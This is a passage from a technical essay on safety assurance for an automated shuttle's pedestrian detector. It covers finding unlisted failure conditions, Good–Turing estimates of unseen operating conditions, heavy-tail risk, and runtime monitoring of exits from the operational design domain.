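A large vision-language model could provide a more independent check, because its training data go far beyond driving. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (2026) compares ten such models, without task-specific training, with two conventional detectors on images chosen for difficult perception conditions. It measures how well the models perform under difficulties that people have already recognised. If the models were used to find new ones, false reports would be the main obstacle. In the tests by Ünal and colleagues,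 Gemini made about 400 false reports for every 1,000 labelled objects. If the shuttle's detector misses five people in 1,000, reviewers would have to search through hundreds of false reports to find them. The model could still be useful for describing frames that another method has already selected, since it might write "reflection in a window" even if that phrase is not on any list.

### Misses that the listed conditions do not explain

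*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) uses statistics to select scenes for experts. The paper's detector finds vehicles in lidar scans recorded mostly on European highways.

1. Experts draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of which conditions influence which. In theirs, weather affects the road surface and the light, and these affect reflection. Reflection, occlusion and truncation, where an object is partly outside the view, then affect whether the detector misses the object.
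2. A program estimates the probabilities from 80% of the data by counting how often the detector missed objects under each combination of conditions.
3. For each object in the other 20%, the program looks up how probable the actual result was. It then calculates the share of training records whose results were at least as improbable, which is the p-value.
4. The program flags a scene if more than 5% of its objects have a p-value of 5% or less.
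5. Experts examine the flagged scenes and suggest new conditions. They add a suggestion to the diagram and repeat the procedure, and if fewer scenes are flagged, the suggestion has some support.

For example, given the listed conditions, the shuttle's detector would be very unlikely to miss a fully visible adult on a dry day. One such miss would be enough to flag a scene with ten people.

On average, the program flagged 3.7% of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine. In the test for missed objects, experts looked at 62 scenes and suggested a cause for 33. They named traffic density and the vehicle's dimensions 20 times each, and cars loaded on a trailer five times. In eight cases, they blamed errors in the labels. Adee and colleagues then tested the suggestions for which they had labelled data, and tried removing truncation from the original diagram.

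| Change to the diagram | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Highway or urban setting affects misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Traffic density affects reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Whether a vehicle is parked, stopped or moving affects misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
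| Truncation no longer affects misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The urban result is inconclusive because only 863 of about 200,500 data points came from urban roads. Traffic density was new to the diagram, but the standard taxonomies already list it. Cars on a trailer are a better example of something a taxonomy might omit, but Adee and colleagues had no labels for them, so they could not test the suggestion.

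They also tested the suggestions on the same recordings that had prompted them, so a fall in flagged scenes is weaker evidence than it would be on new recordings. They acknowledge that traffic density might stand in for some third factor. The method also depends on the labels. If nobody labels the toddler in the pushchair, the program has no miss to flag. It also won't detect a condition present in every recording, such as a badly placed sensor, because the expected miss rate already includes the misses that condition causes.

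### Grouping errors and generating new ones

Other programs group the errors by how similar the images are. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) describes methods that do this in the classifier's own feature space, and others that use CLIP, a network that relates images to text, to describe each group. Grouping by the classifier's features can find weaknesses that no human would name, but engineers may not know what the images in a group have in common.

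These methods need labelled images of the rare cases. With the miss rates assumed earlier, about 43 of the 50 errors in the shuttle's balanced test set would involve wheelchair users. A program would easily find that group, but the company could also have found it by comparing pedestrian types. The remaining six or seven errors are too few to form reliable groups.

Metzen and colleagues at Bosch therefore generate the rare images. Their method, PromptAttack, turns ODD attributes into prompts for the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. For minivans they chose viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. They tested 1,230, enough to include every combination of three values, and generated 16 images for each. They ranked the combinations by a classifier's median confidence in the wrong answer, so that a few badly generated images would not determine the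 ranking.

The procedure was tested on classifiers with planted errors that made them confuse cars of a chosen colour, type and background with trucks. With 16 or more images per combination of these attributes, the search ranked the planted error close to the top.

Metzen and colleagues then tested five ordinary classifiers. One of the worst prompts asked for the rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. VGG16 classified 25% of the resulting images as snowplows, and ViT-B/16 did so for 300 out of 1,000. The researchers suggest that snowplows are more often orange and in snow than minivans are, and that a rear view hides the absence of a plow. Changing only one attribute of an ordinary minivan did not mislead ViT-B/16, so a test that varied one condition at a time would have missed the problem.

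In another experiment, one network classified up to a quarter of the images of certain subgroups of people, defined by age, gender, region and hair, as non-human. The shuttle's ODD separates adults from children but has no attributes for finer age groups, gender, region or hair, so its cell counts could not reveal such a weakness.

The search finds gross errors in listed combinations. If a detector misses 5% of the people in some combination, it has a 44% chance of missing none in 16 images, and the median will hardly change. The search covers only 7% of the minivan combinations, so it can overlook a failure that depends on four or five values together. Metzen and colleagues also note that the generator may draw the wrong object or be unable to draw some groups of people, and that some patterns, such as a particular geometric layout, are hard to express in words.

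The researchers give too little attention to their check against real photographs. The network ConvNeXt-B mistook only 1% of the generated orange minivans for snowplows, which they take as a sign that the images did show minivans. But it made the same mistake on 6 of 16 real photographs chosen to match the prompt. That sample is small, and the selection may have favoured confusing photographs. Even so, anyone who relied on the generated images would have thought that ConvNeXt-B almost never makes this error, but it did so on more than a third of the real ones. The method did find an error that occurs on real images, so it is more useful for discovering weaknesses than for ruling them out.

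PromptAttack cannot find an attribute that engineers left out, because they choose the attributes in advance. Metzen and colleagues describe an open-ended search by Wiles and colleagues as complementary. It starts with a prompt that names only an object, groups the images the classifier gets wrong, and uses descriptions of those groups to refine the prompt. This search could discover an attribute nobody listed, but only if the generator draws it. When Metzen and colleagues asked only for "a car", at least one of 100 combinations of colour, type and background made up less than 0.01% of the images, compared with 1% in an even mixture.

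### Arguing that the remainder does not matter

All these searches leave some conditions undiscovered. Salay and Czarnecki divide the examples missing from a dataset into two groups. Known unknowns resemble examples in the dataset closely enough that a program can derive their labels. A program that adds snow to a picture of a pedestrian, for example, can keep the original label because the pedestrian has not moved. Unknown unknowns are the rest. One of their proposals is to argue that safety-relevant cases are very likely to be either in the dataset or known unknowns, so that errors on unknown unknowns do not affect safety.

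The distinction concerns labels, so it does not show whether the detector is right. A program can derive the label for a pedestrian in artificial snow, but the detector may still miss her. The company therefore has to test the detector on the known unknowns as well as count them.

"Very likely" also needs a number. If $u$ is the share of pedestrians who are unknown unknowns and $m$ the miss rate for the others, the overall miss rate $R$ satisfies

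$$R \le (1-u)\,m + u,$$

because at worst the detector misses every unknown case. With a limit of 0.5% and a measured rate of 0.3% for the others, $u$ must be no more than about 0.2%, or one pedestrian in 500. A coverage argument that accounts for 99% of pedestrians sounds strong but would leave up to five times as many unknown cases as the claim can bear.

Even a remainder of 0.2% can matter. If it consisted mostly of toddlers in pushchairs, the detector could miss all of them and the average would stay within the limit. The argument therefore supports only a claim about the average, and a claim about each group of people needs more support. Salay and Czarnecki suggest combining the argument with novelty detection, which looks for unexpected inputs while the vehicle is driving and can start an emergency response.

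The company could estimate $u$ by having people review a random sample of recordings from ordinary service. The reviewers would notice a pushchair, and probably a reflection if told to look for anything unusual. They would not notice the camera pattern that the detector associates with children, so if an image lacked it, they would see an ordinary child on an ordinary street and count the image as known.

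## Estimating how much of the domain remains unseen

Reviewers estimate how many pedestrians appear in conditions that nobody listed by looking through a random sample of recordings. The shuttle company also needs to know how often it will meet conditions it has never recorded, which it can estimate from how often each condition appears in its data. ISO 21448 requires the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario to be "sufficiently small". Birkemeyer and colleagues note that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to determine how large the set of hazardous scenarios is.

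The usual estimate comes from a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Ecologists use it to estimate what share of the animals in a forest belong to species nobody has caught yet. For the shuttle, the cells of the ODD take the place of species.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose the company makes $n$ observations, and each one has probability $p_k$ of being of kind $k$. The chance that kind $k$ never appears is $(1-p_k)^n$. The expected probability that the next observation is of a kind that has not appeared is therefore

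$$M_n = \sum_k p_k\,(1-p_k)^n.$$

Nobody can calculate this sum directly, because the $p_k$ are unknown. But the company can count $f_1$, the number of kinds that appear exactly once. Any of the $n$ observations could be the single appearance of kind $k$, so the expected value of $f_1$ is $\sum_k n\,p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$. Dividing by $n$ gives

$$E\!\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_k p_k\,(1-p_k)^{n-1} = M_{n-1}.$$

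In a large sample, one observation more or less hardly matters, so $f_1/n$ is a good estimate of the unseen probability, or unseen mass.

We can also see this without algebra. If we take one observation out of the sample at random and treat it as the next to arrive, its kind is new to the rest of the sample only if that kind appeared once. The chance of picking such an observation is $f_1/n$. The derivation doesn't assume that conditions are equally common or that a few dominate, as *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) points out for species of microbes.

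### Counting the shuttle's encounters

Suppose the shuttle's camera records 10,000 encounters with pedestrians in ordinary service, and 40 of the 216 cells appear exactly once. The unseen mass is then about 40/10,000, or 0.4%. At 1,000 encounters a day, about four a day will fall in cells that the company has never recorded. The company could already list its empty cells, and it can now also estimate how often the shuttle will meet them.

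If the detector missed everyone in the unrecorded cells, the company's claim would hold only if those cells made up no more than 0.2% of encounters. Their share is 0.4%, twice that limit. Such a complete failure is unlikely, since Abrecht and colleagues point out that not every rare case is difficult, even if it was absent during development. The company has no evidence for that 0.4% of encounters, but the detector may handle most of them well.

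The estimate is also uncertain. If another 25 cells appear exactly twice, the usual approximation for the standard error, $\sqrt{f_1 + 2f_2}/n$, gives about 0.1 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 0.2% and 0.6%. Guarantees that hold for any distribution are weaker. According to *NOVA* (2026), their error is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about one percentage point here and larger than the estimate.

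We can also use the 25 cells to estimate how much another day of recording would help. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) estimates that each new observation lowers the unseen mass by $2f_2/n^2$. For the shuttle, 1,000 more encounters would reduce the unseen mass from 0.40% to about 0.35%, so the company would probably do better to stage the missing scenes than to wait for them.

### Finer cells, same recordings

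Suppose annotators go back to the same recordings and also label six kinds of clothing and five poses. Each cell splits into 30, for a total of 6,480. If 900 of these finer cells appear exactly once, the estimate is 9%, or 90 encounters a day. Each estimate is correct for its own set of cells. A woman in a dark coat bending to tie her shoe may be the first example in her finer cell, while the coarser division counts her as another adult on a dry day.

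Splitting cells can never reduce the unseen mass, because a recording that fills a fine cell also fills the coarse cell around it. The company would get 0% if it put everything in one cell, and 100% if it described each encounter so precisely that no two matched. The number of cells also limits the expected unseen mass. No term $p_k(1-p_k)^n$ can be larger than about $1/(en)$, where $e$ is 2.718, so the expected unseen mass for $K$ cells is at most $K/(en)$. With 10,000 encounters, that is 0.8% for 216 cells and 24% for 6,480. A company with 216 cells and that many encounters can expect a figure below 1% on any street, so an assessor should not be impressed by it.

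The cells should be fine enough that differences within a cell do not change how well the detector works. If the detector misses twice as many people in dark clothing at night, the company needs clothing as an attribute and 0.4% is too low. If clothing makes no difference, the company can leave it out. It can make this comparison only for recorded attributes. If nobody notes rain capes, even ten million encounters will not reveal that the test set lacks them.

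### Independent draws from a stable street

The derivation assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution and that future encounters come from it too. At 1,000 encounters a day, 10,000 take only ten days to record. If those days are in June, the 0.4% estimate does not account for dark November evenings.

Encounters also come in groups. If a class of 25 children crosses in the rain, their cell contains 25 people, so it does not count towards $f_1$, although the company has met that situation only once. This makes the estimate too low. The company could count occasions instead, but one occasion may include an adult, a child and a wheelchair user, who belong to different cells. *STADS* (2018), which applies species estimates to software testing, deals with inputs that belong to several species at once. The estimate then needs the counts for all discovered species,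 not only those that appeared once or twice.

Labelling errors usually raise the estimate, because a wrong label can put a single person in a cell that should be empty.

The company can test the calculation against the next day's encounters. If the assumptions hold, about four of the next 1,000 encounters will fall in previously empty cells. If 30 do, the street has changed or the first ten days were unusual.

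A new version of the detector may be sensitive to different things, so the company may have to redraw its cells even though the street is the same. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, made a broader point about mileage records, writing that every software update and every change in the surroundings "potentially invalidates previous experience".

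### Estimates from driving data

An estimate from German motorways depends just as heavily on the categories. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) cut the HighD drone recordings into three-second scenarios with up to nine vehicles each. They trained a neural network to sort 9,841 of these scenarios into categories. Three versions of the network used 64, 128 and 253 categories.

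They then added an invented category of a chosen rarity and simulated random draws to estimate how many scenarios a dataset needs for a 95% chance of containing every category, including the invented one. A dataset that large probably contains every category more common than the invented one.

| Categories | Invented category: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
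| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

By this test, the 9,841 scenarios are complete at a rarity of 1 in 1,000 if there are 64 categories, but they are only a third of what is needed if there are 128.

A 95% chance of meeting a category with probability $p$ takes about $3/p$ draws, which explains most of the table. For a category with a probability of 1 in 100,000, that is 300,000 draws, so the last column mostly reflects the rarity that the researchers chose. In the first column, splitting the scenarios into 128 categories probably left at least one category with a single scenario out of 9,841, and that category alone would require about 29,500 draws. The Good–Turing estimate also depends on the categories that appear once.

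Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the number of categories. More categories made the scenarios within each one more alike but did not improve predictions of whether a vehicle would change lanes. The team also balanced the data to make staying in lane, changing to the left and changing to the right about equally common, so the frequencies do not match those on a motorway. They describe the results as approximate because they ran 100,000 simulations instead of the trillions their formula required.

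de Gelder and colleagues object to another measure, which counts distinct sequences of manoeuvres, that nobody knows the total number of sequences and so nobody can calculate a percentage. The Good–Turing estimate avoids this problem because it does not need the total. Somebody still has to decide when two sequences count as the same.

### Blind-spot mass

A condition that appears once in a dataset is tested hardly better than one that never appears. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore add up the probability of all conditions with fewer than $\tau$ observations:

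$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x) < \tau\}.$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability of condition $x$ in operation, $N_n(x)$ is the number of times it appears in the data, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 1$ the formula gives the unseen mass. The shuttle company, which requires 20 people in every cell, would use $\tau = 20$. Another version weights each condition by the harm it could cause, so the company could count a poorly covered cell with children more heavily than one with adults.

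Pal and colleagues then split a model's accuracy into two parts:

$$\text{Acc} = \bigl(1-B_n(\tau)\bigr)\,\text{Acc}_{\text{sup}} + B_n(\tau)\,\text{Acc}_{\text{blind}}.$$

The first accuracy is for the supported conditions, which have at least $\tau$ observations, and the second is for the rest, the blind part. If 9% of the shuttle's encounters are in the blind part, and the detector finds 99.7% of people in the supported part and 95% in the blind part, it finds 99.3% overall. The formula holds for any model because it is a weighted average. Pal and colleagues call it a ceiling imposed by coverage, but it limits accuracy only if the model does badly in the blind part, where by definition there is little data to test this.

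One study's main result is that about 95% of the probability lies in conditions observed fewer than five times. The figure was 0.949 both for 1,674 short recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors and for 275 hospital admissions grouped by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. The study presents this match as evidence of a general property of machine learning in use.

The match is weak evidence, because each figure depends on how finely the data were divided. There are thousands of possible diagnosis codes, so few can occur five times in 275 admissions. The wrist-sensor experiment used finer divisions of tilt and movement intensity than the other experiments did. When the conditions were activities alone, walking had 307 recordings and falling backwards had 122.

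The paper's calculation also misses the probability of conditions that never appeared. The paper introduces the Good–Turing estimate but computes its results by replacing $P(x)$ with the observed share $N_n(x)/n$, which is zero for those conditions. The result is therefore always zero at $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 5$ it is the share of the sample in conditions with one to four observations, which for the hospital is 261 of 275 admissions.

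The Good–Turing method estimates the total probability of all conditions that appeared $r$ times as $(r+1)f_{r+1}/n$, where $f_j$ is the number of conditions that appeared $j$ times. Adding these up from $r = 0$ to $\tau - 1$ gives

$$\hat{B}_n(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{\tau} j\,f_j.$$

The paper's calculation uses the same sum but stops at $\tau - 1$, so its value at five is the Good–Turing estimate for fewer than four observations. Correcting this would leave the 95% unchanged or raise it slightly, so the error matters little there. It would be serious for the shuttle, where the uncorrected method gives an unseen mass of zero instead of 0.4%. The 95% does not apply to the shuttle, because none of the data came from cameras or vehicles.

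### Koopman's heavy tail

Unseen conditions matter most if they are dangerous, and fixing the dangerous ones found in testing may not help much. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary vehicles. Each meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average and completes a billion miles of testing, after which its makers fix everything they found. The vehicles differ only in how many kinds of surprise they can meet. The table adds the expected counts and the Good–Turing estimate to Koopman's figures.

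| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds found | All 100, about ten times each | About 1,000, nearly all of them once |
| Chance that the next surprise is of a new kind | Almost zero | 99% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Far more than a million | 1.01 million |

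The second vehicle has a heavy tail, meaning that a very large number of rare events together make up much of the risk. Its makers fix about 1,000 problems and improve its safety by 1%. Koopman concluded in a June 2018 blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, that a "simplistic drive/fail/fix development process" might never reach acceptable safety. Koopman and Wagner added in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) that finding enough of the unknown hazards could cost more than any developer can afford, on top of the billions of miles needed to demonstrate a low fatality rate by driving alone.

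For example, a developer with 100 million miles of recorded driving would have no recording of about 37% of the kinds of events that happen on average once in 100 million miles. Each kind is rare, but if there are many such kinds, the vehicle will meet one or another of them much more often than once in 100 million miles.

The argument depends on real-world surprises having a heavy tail, which Koopman marked as uncertain in his slide heading, "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". The two vehicles are illustrations. The second case also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. If each of the 1,000 fixes removed 50 kinds with no overlap, half of the surprises would disappear and the vehicle would travel two million miles between them. A fix that teaches a detector to find people in any unusual clothing might remove that many, while a rule for one intersection would not. The benefit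 of the fixes therefore depends as much on how far they carry over as on how many kinds of surprise there are.

Fixes can also fail. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's vehicles to stop for school buses. He thinks robotaxis will need at least a decade to catch enough rare cases for people to accept the remaining risk, if they can do so at all.

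### Recognising a heavy tail in fleet data

Developers tend to be more optimistic about finding and fixing hazards. The trade publication EVMagz reports that Kodiak, a developer of self-driving trucks, aims to turn unknown hazards into known, measurable events. This is worthwhile in either of Koopman's cases, but in the second it would barely lower the total. To find out which case is closer to its own, an operator can sort its fleet's unsafe events by kind and plot the results against miles driven.

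If the tail is heavy, most events will be the first of their kind, and this share will fall slowly. In Koopman's second case, another billion miles would lower the chance of a new kind from 99% to 98%. The number of known kinds would also grow almost in proportion to the fleet. Squair (2018), in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, an email to the same mailing list, warned that very rare events will show up when a company puts ten times as many vehicles on the road. With ten billion miles instead of one, the number of known kinds would grow from about 1,000 to about 9,500 in the second case but stay at 100 in the first.

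An event rate that does not fall is ambiguous by itself. If the same kinds of event keep returning, the fixes are not working, but if new kinds have replaced the old ones, the distribution of events probably has a heavy tail. Moving vehicles into new cities can also produce this second pattern, so the operator should make the comparison within one area.

The result depends on how engineers classify events, just as the shuttle's figure depended on its cells. An engineer who treats "pedestrian in a yellow coat beside a red van in drizzle" as its own kind of event will find a heavy tail in any fleet's data. One sensible rule is to put two events in the same kind if a single fix would have prevented both, and to check this by replaying the second event on software that contains the fix for the first.

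Koopman argues that companies employ remote assistants, who advise a vehicle over a data link, because there are too many rare situations to train for. An assistant can help only if the vehicle requests help, and Koopman warns that learned models tend to be overconfident in situations unlike their training data.

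## Detecting an exit by measuring the declared conditions

The shuttle's safety claim covers only conditions inside the ODD, so the company must be able to tell when the shuttle has left the ODD. The direct approach is to find a signal for each attribute in the written ODD. A program compares each signal with a threshold and reports an ODD exit if any attribute is outside its permitted values. This program is a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the assumptions of the safety claim still hold. It needs no machine learning, and an assessor can read every rule in it.

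| Attribute | Signal | What the signal can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Light sensor, clock, current drawn by the street lamps | A single lamp behind a tree |
| Precipitation | Gauge on the route, thermometer for snow | A shower between the gauge and the shuttle |
| Road | Satellite position and a map | A crossing that the city moved last week |
| Occlusion | The camera only | Anyone the detector misses |
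| Pedestrian type | The camera only | Anyone the detector misses or confuses with someone else |

The ODD also excludes fog, so the company has to measure visibility. Lidar range falls in fog, and a camera can watch a dark sign at a known distance. By the fog formula used for synthetic images, a sign at distance $d$ keeps a share $s = e^{-\beta d}$ of its contrast. The visibility, the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains, is then

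$$V = \frac{3.9}{\beta} = \frac{3.9\,d}{-\ln s}.$$

If a sign 50 metres away keeps 30% of its contrast, the visibility is about 160 metres. Drops on the camera glass also lower the contrast, so this method can indicate fog when the air is clear. That error is on the safe side, but it takes the shuttle out of service.

The company also has to decide what happens when a signal disappears, for instance because the gauge loses its radio link. Because the ODD is restrictive, it seems reasonable to treat an unknown value as an exit. But false alarms add up across attributes. If the light, rain and position monitors each raise one false alarm every 100 hours, at different times, the shuttle stops unnecessarily about once every 33 hours.

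### Who sets the requirements

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, which contains the hierarchy of attributes, excludes monitoring requirements from its scope. Its 2022 draft called for a fallback when the vehicle leaves the ODD. National law can impose the duty to detect an exit. The German Road Traffic Act requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to recognise its limits and put itself into a state of minimal risk when it reaches the edge of its defined operating area, as cited in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026), a paper on remotely driven vehicles.

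UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, distinguishes two kinds of exit. If the system knows of an event in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must ask the driver to take over early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does not respond. If the event is unplanned, such as sudden bad weather, the system must ask as soon as it detects it. The manufacturer declares the situations that trigger a request, and the approval authority assesses them. The regulation also calls for strategies to detect conditions that shorten the sensors' range, such as heavy rain, and to compensate for them, for instance by slowing down, but it does not set a rainfall rate.

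UN Regulation 185 is a broader regulation for automated driving. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UNECE body, adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

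Regulation 185 covers buses as well as cars and lorries, so a vehicle like the shuttle would probably fall under it, but the company would probably still have to choose thresholds. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Working groups were still drafting guidance on interpreting the rules in mid-2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

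### How far the shuttle drives before the exit registers

The shuttle's ODD averages rain over one minute, and at 25 km/h the shuttle covers 417 metres in that time. Suppose a shower of $r$ mm/h starts abruptly on a dry street, and the gauge updates its average every second. The average passes the limit of 7.6 mm/h after

$$t = 60 \times \frac{7.6}{r}\ \text{seconds}.$$

| Rain | Time until the exit registers | Distance driven |
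|---|---|---|
| 8 mm/h | 57 s | 396 m |
| 12 mm/h | 38 s | 264 m |
| 50 mm/h | 9 s | 63 m |

The delay is longest for rain just above the limit, when the shuttle drives almost the full 417 metres before the exit registers. It can be longer still if the gauge sends only one figure a minute. If a shower of 12 mm/h starts with 38 seconds of the minute left, that minute's average stays within the limit. The exit then registers at the end of the next minute, 98 seconds after the rain began, when the shuttle has driven 680 metres.

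The ODD defines rain by its one-minute average, so the shuttle formally stays inside its domain until that average crosses the limit, and the exit is detected without delay. The safety claim therefore covers the distance travelled before then, even though the camera is exposed to the full shower from the first second. The company has to include the opening minute of heavy showers in its tests or shorten the averaging period.

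Shortening the averaging period may not be possible with an ordinary rain gauge. A common type collects rain in a small bucket that tips after every 0.2 mm. In steady rain of 7 mm/h, the bucket tips about every 100 seconds, so a one-minute reading is either 0 or 12 mm/h and never close to the true rate. The company would need a faster instrument, such as an optical one, even to apply the rainfall limit it has already declared.

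A safety margin can cover part of the delay. The monitor raises the alarm before conditions reach the ODD's limit, so that the shuttle has time to stop or hand over control. Suppose rain increases by 2 mm/h every minute. The one-minute average lags the actual rate by 30 seconds, or 1 mm/h, and the shuttle may need another minute to reach a place where it can stop safely, during which the rain increases by another 2 mm/h. The alarm then has to come 3 mm/h below the limit, at 4.6 mm/h. That threshold excludes nearly 60% of the moderate-rain band, which the company had promised to serve, and leaves no allowance for gauge error. A weather radar that shows the shower approaching would allow a smaller margin, but no practical margin is enough for a cloudburst that starts overhead.

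A geofence is easier to monitor because the boundary is on the map long before the shuttle reaches it. Gentle braking at 1 m/s² from 25 km/h takes 24 metres, a second of reaction time adds 7 metres, and the satellite position may be wrong by 5 metres. The company can therefore set the alarm 36 metres inside the boundary and lose almost none of its operating area.

As Brettin and colleagues read J3016, a system may operate briefly in conditions outside its ODD after a rapid change in the environment, such as bad weather or obscured lane lines, and this need not count as an ODD exit. "Briefly" has no numerical definition, so the company should state its own time limit.

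### Crossing the boundary again and again

Rain that hovers around 7.6 mm/h could take the shuttle out of its domain and back ten times in 20 minutes. If the shuttle stopped each time it left the domain, the service would be useless and following drivers would have to cope with repeated braking. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for leaving and returning. The shuttle might stop when the reading passes 7.6 mm/h and resume only after it has stayed below 5 mm/h for ten minutes, much as a thermostat switches the heating on and off at different temperatures.

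Hysteresis acts only on crossings that the monitor registers. Brettin and colleagues distinguish three things that can happen when an automated vehicle reaches the edge of its ODD: it hands over as planned, it detects the edge and starts a fallback, or it does not detect the edge and keeps driving. In the last case, the vehicle may go on driving well until something breaks. It then has to rely on an emergency manoeuvre that nobody designed for those conditions, and Brettin and colleagues think it may be a matter of luck whether the manoeuvre works.

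They add that a vehicle near a boundary may switch in and out many times without detecting it, particularly if the boundary is a single sharp threshold. Their examples are a delay of 250 milliseconds on the radio link to a remote operator and a humidity of 90%. They leave the analysis of this switching to future work, so how often it happens is an open question. The shuttle company could answer it for rain by running a second, faster gauge beside the first for a few months and counting the times when only the faster one read above the limit.

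A margin helps more than hysteresis here. If the alarm threshold is 4.6 mm/h, the shuttle is still 3 mm/h inside its domain when the rain crosses the threshold, even if the gauge misses the crossing. But the margin has to exceed the fluctuations that the gauge smooths out, and rain can fluctuate by far more than 3 mm/h.

### An argument for exits

A safety case has to connect these measurements to the claim that leaving the domain is acceptably safe. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, work through an example for automated trucks that drive between logistics hubs. The part of the trucks' ODD they show includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall. They accept that exits are inevitable in an environment nobody can specify fully, so their top claim, supported by three others, is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when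 it leaves its ODD.

1. The truck classifies the value of each attribute correctly. This splits into one claim about the type of road and another about snowfall.
2. It compares those values with the permitted ones and classifies an exit as an exit.
3. An event classified as an exit triggers a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the truck to a stop in a way that keeps the danger low.

Their general template had only the first two claims, and they added the third for the trucks. They treat the omission as a sign that the template needs correcting. The third claim is easy to miss because the first two seem to cover all of monitoring, but even a perfect monitor doesn't protect anyone if the truck keeps driving after the monitor detects an exit.

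All three steps have to succeed. If a truck classifies heavy snow correctly 98% of the time, detects the resulting exit 99.9% of the time and completes the manoeuvre 99% of the time, and the failures are independent, it handles 96.9% of these exits. Most of the failures come from misclassifying the snow.

To keep the snowfall claim under review after release, Loba and colleagues suggest tracking how often the truck misses heavy snowfall. If the miss rate exceeds its threshold, engineers look for the cause. They may find that the threshold rested on a wrong assumption and adjust only that. If trucks are driving in snow they cannot recognise, engineers narrow the ODD or change the sensors, then rewrite the affected part of the argument. Loba and colleagues also propose tracking how often a manoeuvre ends in a safe stop.

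The example is deliberately minimal and contains no measured rates. The indicator is hard to use, partly because the truck cannot count its own misses. Its record has to be compared with another source, such as roadside weather stations, which also make errors. Heavy snow is also rare, so the estimate is imprecise. If the stations show 40 occasions in a winter and the trucks missed two, the estimated miss rate is 5%, but the data are consistent with rates from about 0.6% to 17%. The operator also needs to track false alarms, because a monitor that always reports heavy snow has a miss rate of zero.

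### Learning a domain that the sensors can monitor

A written ODD can contain attributes that nothing on the vehicle measures. A monitor can instead start from the available signals and learn which of their values go with safe behaviour. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) work on runtime monitors of this kind in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*. The monitors are meant to keep a system within the environment where it is safe. A later version of their framework treats the system as a black box, so it can be applied without knowledge of the network inside.

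The monitor receives a sequence of observations and predicts whether the system is about to leave its domain. For the shuttle, the observations might be recent rainfall, light level and speed over the past few minutes. Engineers run the system under many conditions, record whether it stayed safe, and fit a rule to the observations. They then compare the rule's predictions with the system's behaviour, add the cases where the two disagree to the data, and fit the rule again.

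"Domain" here instead means the conditions in which running the component does not endanger the vehicle, whether or not its makers designed it for those conditions. The learned version can correct an arbitrary limit such as the shuttle's 7.6 mm/h. It can also be wrong, because the rule depends on the quality of the runs that produced it, and simulated runs introduce the sim-to-real gap.

The evidence for the framework is a case study in autonomous driving, which shows that the method can be applied but not how well it works for other vehicles. Cluitmans's bachelor's thesis, *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (2025), applies a variation in which the rule is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow. Cluitmans argues for predicting an exit rather than only detecting it, because a reaction after the violation often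 comes too late.

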